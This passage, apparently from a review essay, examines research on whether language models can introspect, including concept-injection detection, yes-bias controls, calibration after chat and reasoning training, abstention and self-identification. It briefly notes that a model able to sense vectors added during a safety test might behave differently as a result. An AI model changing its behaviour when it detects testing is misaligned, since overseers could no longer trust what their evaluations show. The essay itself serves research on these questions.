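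The 39.9% is an average probability across nine concepts, not the share of trials in which the model named the concept. It also doesn't show that an accurate explanation is what helps. The researchers tried different descriptions of the experiment and different background texts. They measured accuracy as the average of the correct "yes" rate with an injection and the correct "no" rate without one, so guessing would give 50%.

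| What the prompt said the researchers had done | No background text | Document about introspection | Best other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept into the activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Retrained the weights to favour a concept (false) | 52% | 84% | 61% |
| Made a concept "more salient", by an unstated method | 68% | 72–84% | 84% |

The model did better when the prompt gave a false account of the change than when it gave the true one. With the vague description, meaningless filler worked best as background text. The model therefore seems unable to identify what kind of change the researchers had made. The question in the vague version, whether any concept seemed particularly salient, was also easier. A model could answer it correctly because the concept was active, without detecting that anyone had put it there.

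The document's effect also varied between models, raising accuracy to 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B but lowering it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama-3.3-70B, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers used a method called the logit lens to see where the answer came from. It applies the model's output layer to the hidden states at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model may therefore have contained much better evidence of the injection than its answers revealed, although this method shows only that the information was there, not that the model had recognised what it meant.

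### Does an injection simply make a model say yes?

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that a bias towards "yes" explained the whole effect in one case. They tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and subtracted its output layer's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96 for the question about injected thoughts, a strong preference for "NO". A strong injection at the first layer raised the difference by 3.19 for that question, but also by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

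The result also shows how a common control can fail. A difference d between the two scores gives this chance of "yes", counting only the two answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 3.2 to the difference for every question. The first row below is close to Llama's figures, and the second is invented.

| Question | Difference before | P(yes) before | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|
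| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | 31% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −12 | 0.0006% | 0.015% |

The push towards "yes" was identical on the detection question and the control question. But a researcher who only counted answers would see many more detections and no change on the control question, and might conclude that the effect was specific to introspection. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counted answers in this way, so it can't rule out such a push.

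Some results from Qwen-32B fit this explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections hardly changed how it answered questions with obvious answers. On questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by as much as 25.8 percentage points. With some background texts, it shifted more on these questions than on the question about injection.

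But a constant push can't explain all the Qwen results. Without the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, which is equivalent to adding about 0.4 to the score difference. With the document, it raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, equivalent to adding about 4.4. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages, but the same injection clearly had a much larger effect when the prompt included the document.

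Evidence from larger models also counts against the idea that injections push models toward answering "yes" to any question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with the logit lens. Even in trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection. But on ordinary questions whose answer is no, injections tended to lower the ratio.

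A bias could still be specific to strange questions about injection. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the experiment but asked Qwen about impossible things. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. In 16.3% of its coherent replies, it also said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. Qwen claimed to detect injections more often, at rates of roughly 30% to 60% at the layers they tested, so the absurd answers don't account for all the detections. But they suggest that a good share could come from a general readiness to accept odd claims.

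Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions. They showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one it was. At the best layer and strength, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. In another test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In both tests, the model did better than guessing only when the injection was in an early layer, not a late one.

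The researchers traced the first result to attention. In a simpler version of the test, they injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2. At the next layer, attention increased most to that sentence in all 32 attention heads, the units that draw on earlier tokens. Later layers gradually turned this attention pattern into an answer, while the injected signal faded.

This rules out a bias towards "yes", but the model may have named whichever sentence attracted the most attention. A useful control would be to ask a different question about the same ten sentences, such as which is the most boring. If the model still named the sentence with the injection, its success would show that injections attract attention, not that it had understood the question. Hahami and colleagues describe the result as partial introspection, but think it uses the same general mechanisms as ordinary text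 processing.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lindsey required a model to both detect an injected concept and name it. Lederman and Mahowald tested detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, and discarded incoherent replies. The table shows the range of results across layers.

| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Named the right concept | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
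|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 21.3% |

Neither model claimed a detection without an injection, but this was based on only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

"Apple" seems to be a default answer for Qwen. When asked to "Name a word" with no injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A model influenced by a concept tends to mention it eventually, which would explain the correct guesses.

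The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The model that graded the replies had instructions to be very lenient and to count any related concept as correct. If Qwen answered "weather" when the concept was "lightning", the reply counted as correct. Only clearly unrelated guesses counted as wrong, which partly explains why the wrong guesses had no connection to the injected concepts.

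Three further experiments give better support. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection stayed about the same, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. In the third, they measured how far into a reply the model's guess appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

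Lindsey also injected reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect them about as often as ordinary vectors, but the words it named followed no pattern.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen-32B, gave it a numbered list of all nine, and read the probability of each number in layers near the end of the model. With the most favourable prompt, these readings carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept had been injected. "Programming" was identifiable 99.9% of the time, and "cats" and "bread" never were. The readings also tended to carry more information under prompts where detection was higher.

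The two results are compatible. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injected concept can persist in a model's hidden states and affect its choice from a list, even if the model hasn't recognised the concept as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their data, detection was no better than chance under the prompt with the most information about the concept. The link between detecting an injection and choosing the right concept from a list also disappeared in the larger models.

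### The circuit behind a detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, co-written by Lindsey, traced how Gemma3-27B produces its answer. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content, and found two groups of features that matter to the answer.

The first group, called gates, is most active when nothing is injected and pushes the model to answer "No". The second, called evidence carriers, contains hundreds of thousands of features. Each responds to changes in a particular direction, and some respond to particular subjects. For example, one that responds to geological terms becomes active after an injection of "granite". Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

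The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but returned the most important gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also did the reverse, setting the gates to their suppressed level without injecting a concept, and the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a change, then had it complete the concept's name. Returning the gates to normal lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting a change and naming the concept, although the evidence carriers contain some information about the concept.

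The study also tested whether a single "yes" direction could explain detection. If it could, an injection that pushes the model towards "yes" would push it towards "no" when reversed. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. A mechanism that responds to unusual activity in general can explain this result, but a single "yes" direction can't.

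The gates seem to develop during the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Gemma's base model claimed to detect thoughts in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo, another family of models, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training the models only to copy good responses didn't produce it.

Models' default behavior also hides much of the ability. Training models to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's hidden states that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false positives. Because that training used the correct replies, this result shows what the model can learn to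 report. The result from removing the refusal direction is better evidence about what it could already detect.

### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

If the circuit detects unusual activity, it might respond to anything unusual, including odd text. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the hidden states unchanged but put something strange in the prompt, such as a statement that the model is obsessed with a certain concept.

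The researchers first let the models choose between only two answers, an injected thought or no change. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much as Claude had, with few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. But both models also reported injected thoughts when the researchers had only changed the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injected thought.

On its own, this is weak evidence of confusion, because a model that noticed the strange text had no accurate answer to choose, and "injected thought" was arguably the closer of the two options. So the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then did little better than guessing and mostly chose the injection. Gemma mostly chose "no change", and Qwen reported some kind of change in at most 7.7% of cases. None of the models reliably told the two kinds of change apart.

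Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment may come from detecting irregularities in general. This seems right for the models they tested, and it fits Qwen-32B's good performance when its prompt described the wrong kind of change.

But the failure may reflect problems with the test as much as limits on introspection. A model doesn't need to inspect its hidden states to spot a sentence saying that it is obsessed with a concept, because the sentence is in the prompt. A model that can't classify even this case may have trouble with the three-way question itself. Answers also often depended on the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. A fairer test would first confirm that the model can recognise manipulated text when nothing has been injected.

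Nobody outside Anthropic can run the test on Claude, because it requires access to the model's hidden states. Lindsey ran a related test in which he injected a word while Claude read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and every model did both tasks well above chance. This means an injected word doesn't simply replace the text the model reads. But Lindsey specified in each question which kind of information to report, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude could tell on its own whether something unusual came from the text or from an injection.

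### Learning to report a hidden state from examples

Another kind of experiment leaves the model's hidden states unchanged. Ji-An and colleagues adapted it from neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a live reading of it. As Singh and colleagues describe the method, researchers choose a direction in the model's hidden states and measure how far the hidden state for each of many sentences points along it. They give each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether its score is high or low. The model sees a series of labeled sentences, then has to predict the label of a new one. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor its own activations.

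The sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. One way to choose the direction was to train a classifier to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The resulting labels nearly match a distinction any reader can see, so a model could predict them by noticing that one group of sentences describes bad behaviour.

Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier. The classifier still produced a direction in the hidden states, but the direction had no obvious meaning. The accuracy of two Llama models fell to nearly what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

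Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions that they found without moral labels, by looking for the main ways the hidden states varied. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels for these directions from the model's initial representation of the words, before any of its layers had processed them. The classifiers generally did at least as well as the model.

This shows that the original success didn't require access to hidden states, but the models could still have such access. A meaningless direction among the thousands of numbers in a hidden state is hard to learn from a limited number of examples, even for a classifier that can read every number. Using such a classifier as a benchmark would make the shuffled test more informative. If the classifier succeeded with the same examples and the model failed, the model would probably lack access to that direction.

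Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) applied the method to beliefs. They measured whether a model's hidden states favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. The model then had to predict the result as one of three levels. According to Singh and colleagues, Llama 3-70B predicted the level for the learned fact with 46% accuracy, while always giving the most common level would have scored 42%. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50%. Well-known facts are probably harder to override, so the names alone help predict which belief the hidden states will favour.

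### A control that changed its meaning

Lederman and Mahowald revised their interpretation of one experiment after publishing it. They had shown a model a transcript of a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, then asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. They had actually injected a thought into the model answering the question, which had no evidence about whether the model in the transcript had received one.

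At many layers, the model claimed that the other model had an injected thought about as often as it claimed to have one itself. This suggests that the injection made it say "yes" to any question of this kind. But at some early layers, it made the claim much more often about itself. The first version of the paper took this gap as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model was detecting its own state and not just inferring from the text that something was odd.

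However, the two prompts also differed in length and format, since only the question about the other model followed a long transcript. When the researchers put the question about the model itself into the same long format, detection at the early layers fell to about the same level as for the other model. The gap came from the prompt's length or format, not from which model the question was about.

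They then tried a short prompt about another model. Claims about the other model became much more common, but often remained less common than claims about the model itself. The remaining gap gives some support to direct access, but the prompt used an unfamiliar format with two named AI models. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in their original conclusion, though they still think the models introspect at the layers where the gap is large.

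### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of the disagreement is about what models can do, and further experiments could settle it.

| Factual question | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is detection only a push towards "yes"? | Yes in Llama-3.1-8B, apparently not in several larger models | Control questions that start with the same probability of "yes" |
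| Does a model detect what the concept is? | Detection and naming are largely separate in the open models studied | A grader that scores related guesses separately |
| Can a model tell an injection from strange text? | Three open models could not | The same test on Claude, and on models that can recognise the strange text |

The remaining disagreement is about what to call the ability. Both sides broadly accept the account of Gemma's circuit, in which a change in the hidden states suppresses features that would otherwise produce a "No". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* treats this as a genuine and fairly complex form of detection that depends on the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues agree that the study is an important step, but say the circuit could be doing ordinary processing of unusual input. They think introspection requires a second process that is about the first.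 They compare detection to judging whether a film review is positive, which also relies on the model's hidden states but isn't called introspection.

The comparison is incomplete because anyone can read a film review, but the text in an injection trial is the same whether or not the researchers have injected anything. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the original two-way test therefore meets the requirement of privileged access, but they don't consider that sufficient.

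Lindsey also wants evidence that a model represents the fact that it has a certain thought, and says his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid most of the argument by proposing the term "intervention reporting" for what they measured, and they do not claim that the model monitors its own thinking.

The choice of word matters little to a developer who adds vectors to a model during a safety test. A model that can detect only that something is unusual, and would guess "apple" if asked what it was, might still behave differently as a result.

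## How much depends on which model is tested and how it was trained?

Injecting a concept into a small Llama model only made it more likely to say "yes", while several larger models seemed to detect something. Size may not explain the difference, because most of the larger models also came from other developers and had different training. Papers on self-knowledge often fail to separate four differences between models: family (models that one developer builds from similar data and designs), size, training after the base stage, and version. Version includes whether outsiders can download the weights or must use a commercial interface.

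In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers checked these estimates against US life tables. Five models marketed as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups guessed about equally well. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, barely changed as the questions got harder, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty.

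The gap in average ECE between the reasoning and chat models may not be due to reasoning training, because the groups also differed in model age and size. The reasoning group included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, while the chat group included the older Haiku 3 and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. Among the chat models alone, ECE ranged from 0.085 for GPT-4o to 0.267 for Haiku 3, a wider spread than the gap between the two averages. To attribute that gap to reasoning training, researchers would have to keep family, size and version fixed.

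### What chat training does to calibration

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated before the training that made it a chat model, and less so afterwards. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI did not release the weights of either version.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a similar comparison on six open models. They also separated the extra training from the chat template that usually comes with it. The template is the set of markers that divides a conversation into the user's turns and the model's. They gave each model MMLU multiple-choice questions in three forms and calculated the ECE from the probabilities it assigned to all four options.

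| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so most of the loss in calibration came from the tuning. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. In every family, calibration worsened less in the larger model, but the family mattered too. After tuning, the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was worse calibrated than the Llama model with 8 billion. The claim that chat training ruins calibration is fair for the smallest Gemma model but not for the largest Llama.

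Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model an answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 when they stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 when they stated it as a phrase. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it.

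That advice may help less than the improved ECE suggests. In the main test, the researchers put each of the four options into the conversation in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and any general drop in confidence would have improved the ECE. The bias seems real, since it also appeared on open questions about maths, facts and common misconceptions.

### Do reasoning models know their limits better?

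Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them on examples of such reasoning, with reinforcement learning that rewards final answers a program confirms are correct, or with both.

Two papers seem to disagree about how well reasoning models judge their answers, but their findings are compatible. Reasoning models can be better calibrated than chat models and still be overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models and found them typically overconfident, often with more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. It did not test any chat models for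 comparison.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) conflicts more seriously, because it tested one of the same pairs of models and found worse calibration on factual questions. The pair is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Each cell gives the chat model's result first.

| Questions | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
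|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yoon and colleagues | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| AIME (competition maths) | Zeng and colleagues | 10% → 66% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Zeng and colleagues | 39% → 63% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| FreshQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
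| SimpleQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

The studies tested the same models, so differences between models can't explain the split. Differences between the tasks explain much more of it. Yoon and colleagues required an answer to every question. Zeng and colleagues let the models decline, and for factual questions they calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using only the questions a model attempted. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the chat model declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning model declined 76. The reasoning model's ECE therefore includes many questions that the chat model skipped. Most of those extra answers must have been wrong, because the reasoning model's accuracy was barely higher than the chat model's.

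The improvements also have different causes. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On AIME, that gives about 85% for the chat model and 90% for the reasoning model, so ECE fell because the reasoning model got far more answers right, even though its confidence was higher. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed about the same while average confidence fell from about 85% to 77%, so lower confidence reduced the ECE.

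Yoon and colleagues argue that the written reasoning itself improves calibration. When they added three examples of long reasoning to the prompt of GLM-4, a chat model, without retraining it, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Removing detours such as abandoned alternatives from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning raised its ECE from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837.

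The paper lists the same results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, to three decimal places, on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying error. If Qwen3's results are the wrong ones, the paper's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off is unreliable, but its experiments with prompts and edited reasoning are unaffected.

More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's calibration. Mei and colleagues state in their abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average the models' calibration improved as the reasoning budget grew. It got worse on SimpleQA, where extra reasoning hardly improved the answers. On questions that a model got wrong at every budget, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, this rise shows that the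 models became more confident in those answers, but not whether their confidence in correct answers rose even more.

### Why reasoning models rarely decline

The two Qwen models were trained separately after the base stage, so the reasoning model may never have learned to say "I don't know", rather than having lost the habit. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison by testing two reasoning models against the finished chat models they were built from. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't given the dog's weight. The reasoning models declined such questions 24% less often on average, even in maths and science.

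Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training the model to copy good responses and to learn from pairs of better and worse ones mostly made it more willing to decline to answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made it less willing. They suspect the reward is the cause. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess.

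*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar effect on confidence. Rewarding Qwen3-8B only for correct answers raised its average confidence from about 88% to more than 98%, and its overconfidence grew.

AbstentionBench mostly tests whether models recognise questions that nobody could answer as asked, not whether they can judge their own answers. It also scores only the final reply, so it misses the doubt that the reasoning models often expressed in their working before answering anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. A reasoning model can therefore have useful information about its limits, give fairly well-calibrated confidence when asked, and still almost never decline a question.

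Larger models do better on some tests of self-knowledge but not others. They were better at grading their own answers in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, and Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size. But size made almost no difference on AbstentionBench, which compared Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, and frontier scale did not help models predict their own behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations.

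### Can developers train self-knowledge?

If ordinary training damages a model's reports about itself, developers could try rewarding accurate ones. Two methods with similar names reward quite different things.

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models invent tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves. Each model then judged each task eight times, and its reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. Eight matching judgements would earn the full reward even if they were all wrong, so the method trains consistency rather than accuracy. The models also learned to invent tasks trivially easy to agree on, which the researchers had to filter out.

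After up to 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of agreement with itself had risen from 33.6% to 43.1%, which Kale and Dhami describe as a gain of 28%. That test is very close to what the training rewarded. The only outside test was SelfAware, the set of answerable and unanswerable questions, where F1 rose from 56% to 63% for Llama and from 62% to 68% for a Qwen model. But Kale and Dhami used equal numbers of the two kinds of question, so a model that called every question unanswerable would score 67% if F1 were calculated the way Yin and colleagues did. These gains are therefore weak evidence that either model learned more about its limits.

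Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, checked the models against the facts. In separate conversations, they asked a model a trivia question and asked whether it knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best copies. The scoring was:

| | Claimed to know | Denied knowing |
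|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answered wrongly | 0 | 1 |

A model gains nothing under this scheme by getting answers wrong on purpose and then denying that it knows them.

The researchers measured the effect with a version of d' in which the hit rate is how often the model claims to know answers it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it claims to know answers it gets wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, d' rose from 0.29 before training to 1.02 after. The published percentages imply that the model claimed to know about 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and about 71% and 31% after.

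GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and, by the same calculation, claimed to know about 77% of the answers it got wrong. The earlier GPT-5 had mostly made the opposite mistake with share prices, denying that it knew values it could pick from a list. Both the questions and the version changed, so it is unclear which explains the reversal.

Park and colleagues point out that their small model outscored GPT-5.2, but the comparison isn't fair. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the questions right and the small model 51%, so GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes, and those may have been harder to spot.

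The evidence that these gains carry over to other questions is better than it is for KnowRL. The researchers trained the models only on English trivia, but report improvements on other datasets, in other languages, and on invented facts they had taught the models beforehand. The invented facts are the most useful test, because the training had never asked the models whether they knew them. All of these tests concern factual recall, so they don't show that a model would become better at predicting whether it can finish a programming task.

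Training aimed at calibration has a similar limit. Lee and Lee (2026) write in *RL-ARC* that existing methods leave models overconfident on data unlike their training data and somewhat reduce their reasoning performance. They report that their method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, improves calibration on unfamiliar data with little loss of reasoning performance.

### Models that deny having preferences

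Training can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it knows. DeTure (2026) ran about 40 conversations with each of 115 models for *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*. Each model was asked to choose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment". It then wrote the piece, described what its thinking had been like, and rated it on 16 scales, including one from "simulated" to "authentic". A language model marked the replies in which the tested model denied having preferences or experience.

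Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening replies and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the later reflections. Most of the 115 models rarely did either, but the rates varied widely between model families. The Qwen 3.5 models made these denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both stages. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% in the opening reply to 85% in the reflection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 50%.

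DeTure attributes the denials to training, calls them misrepresentation, and argues that a model trained this way can't be trusted to report on anything else about itself. The differences between model families make training a likely cause, but a survey of finished models can't show which stage of training was responsible, as a comparison with their base versions might. It also can't show that the denials are false. A model can follow an instruction to name a writing prompt without enjoying anything, and its reply could be just as much a product of training as a denial.

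In one of the study's main findings, models that denied having preferences at the start of a conversation were about four to six times as likely to deny experience later. This figure pools conversations from all the models, so a few model families that nearly always deny both could produce most of the gap, even if the opening reply had no influence on the later one.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight open chat models with up to 9 billion parameters, with and without the chat template. With the same weights, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and less language such as "I feel" when the template was used. In three of the models, Maczan also found a direction in the hidden states that could be used to increase or reduce the disclaimers. A "no" in an introspection experiment may therefore be a habitual response to the chat format. This fits the finding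 that weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse made it report many more injected concepts.

### Which model is this?

The newest models often can't fully identify themselves. For *LLMs don't know who they are*, published on 5 December 2026, Variengien ran quick experiments asking the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which normally include the name). They correctly identified their family but not their tier (such as Haiku or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

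The models also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from its lightest tier, gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Recent models tended to underestimate their scores. They barely changed their estimates when they had web access and could run code to test themselves. Most changes came when a model worked out when its training data ended and assumed that it must be a model released after that date.

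Variengien suggests that models judge themselves mainly by what people have written about earlier models, rather than by their own performance. That would explain the low estimates, since text from before a model's release can describe only its predecessors. The result doesn't contradict Barkan and colleagues, whose models overestimated their chances on particular programming tasks, because a model can underrate its general ability and still be overconfident about a specific task.

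### When the tested model no longer exists

Researchers using a commercial model may not know exactly which model they are testing. They send questions to a named service, and the company can change the weights, the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the default amount of reasoning without announcing it. The company can also retire the model. Researchers using a model with open weights can keep a copy and run the same test years later.

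Suppose one team measures an AUROC of 0.80, and a year later another team repeats the test on a model with the same name and gets 0.65. The first result may have been a fluke or a grading error, or the company may have changed the model. Only rerunning the test on the original model could show which explanation is right, and outside researchers can't do that once the company has withdrawn it. Testing its successor can't replace the rerun, because the successor may differ in size and training.

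The model names in published papers don't always identify the exact version tested. Mei and colleagues, for example, list one model as "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", which includes a version number and a date, and another as "deepseek-reasoner", which includes neither.

Limited access also prevents some tests on models that are still available, such as tests that need token probabilities or hidden states. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 and found mixed effects on whether it declined to answer, but they couldn't see what the setting changed inside the model.

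In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated concept injection experiments on a wide range of models and concluded that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. He writes that only the leading companies can directly test the models that are the most plausible candidates for real introspection. He argues that researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different.

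## How should claims about self-knowledge be stated and replicated?

A claim about "GPT-5" becomes hard to check once OpenAI changes or withdraws the model. A claim about "language models" is even harder to check, because no experiment can test them all. Many conflicts between studies of self-knowledge come from conclusions that leave out what the researchers tested.

The same problem affects tests of other abilities. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

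### What a complete claim contains

A claim about self-knowledge should name the model and version, what the model is supposed to know about itself, the kind of task, the elicitation, the metric, the comparison and the uncertainty. In a sentence, it could look like this:

*[Model and version] can report [fact about itself] on [kind of task] when researchers use [elicitation]. It scores [metric], compared with [score] for [comparison], and the difference is uncertain by [interval].*

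A claim about a model's self-knowledge should specify the model version, including the reasoning setting. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about misusing tools when reasoning was off but answered it when reasoning was on.

Claims about self-knowledge should also specify carefully which fact they concern, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this point to hidden states. A model's hidden states must at some point encode whether it will refuse a question or make something up, because the model produces that behavior, but they need not encode whether an answer is true.

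Two papers on predicting behaviour have subtitles that seem to contradict each other. Binder and colleagues' is "Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection", and Blandfort and Pawar's is "What Language Models Say About Themselves Is Generic". Here are both claims in the fuller form:

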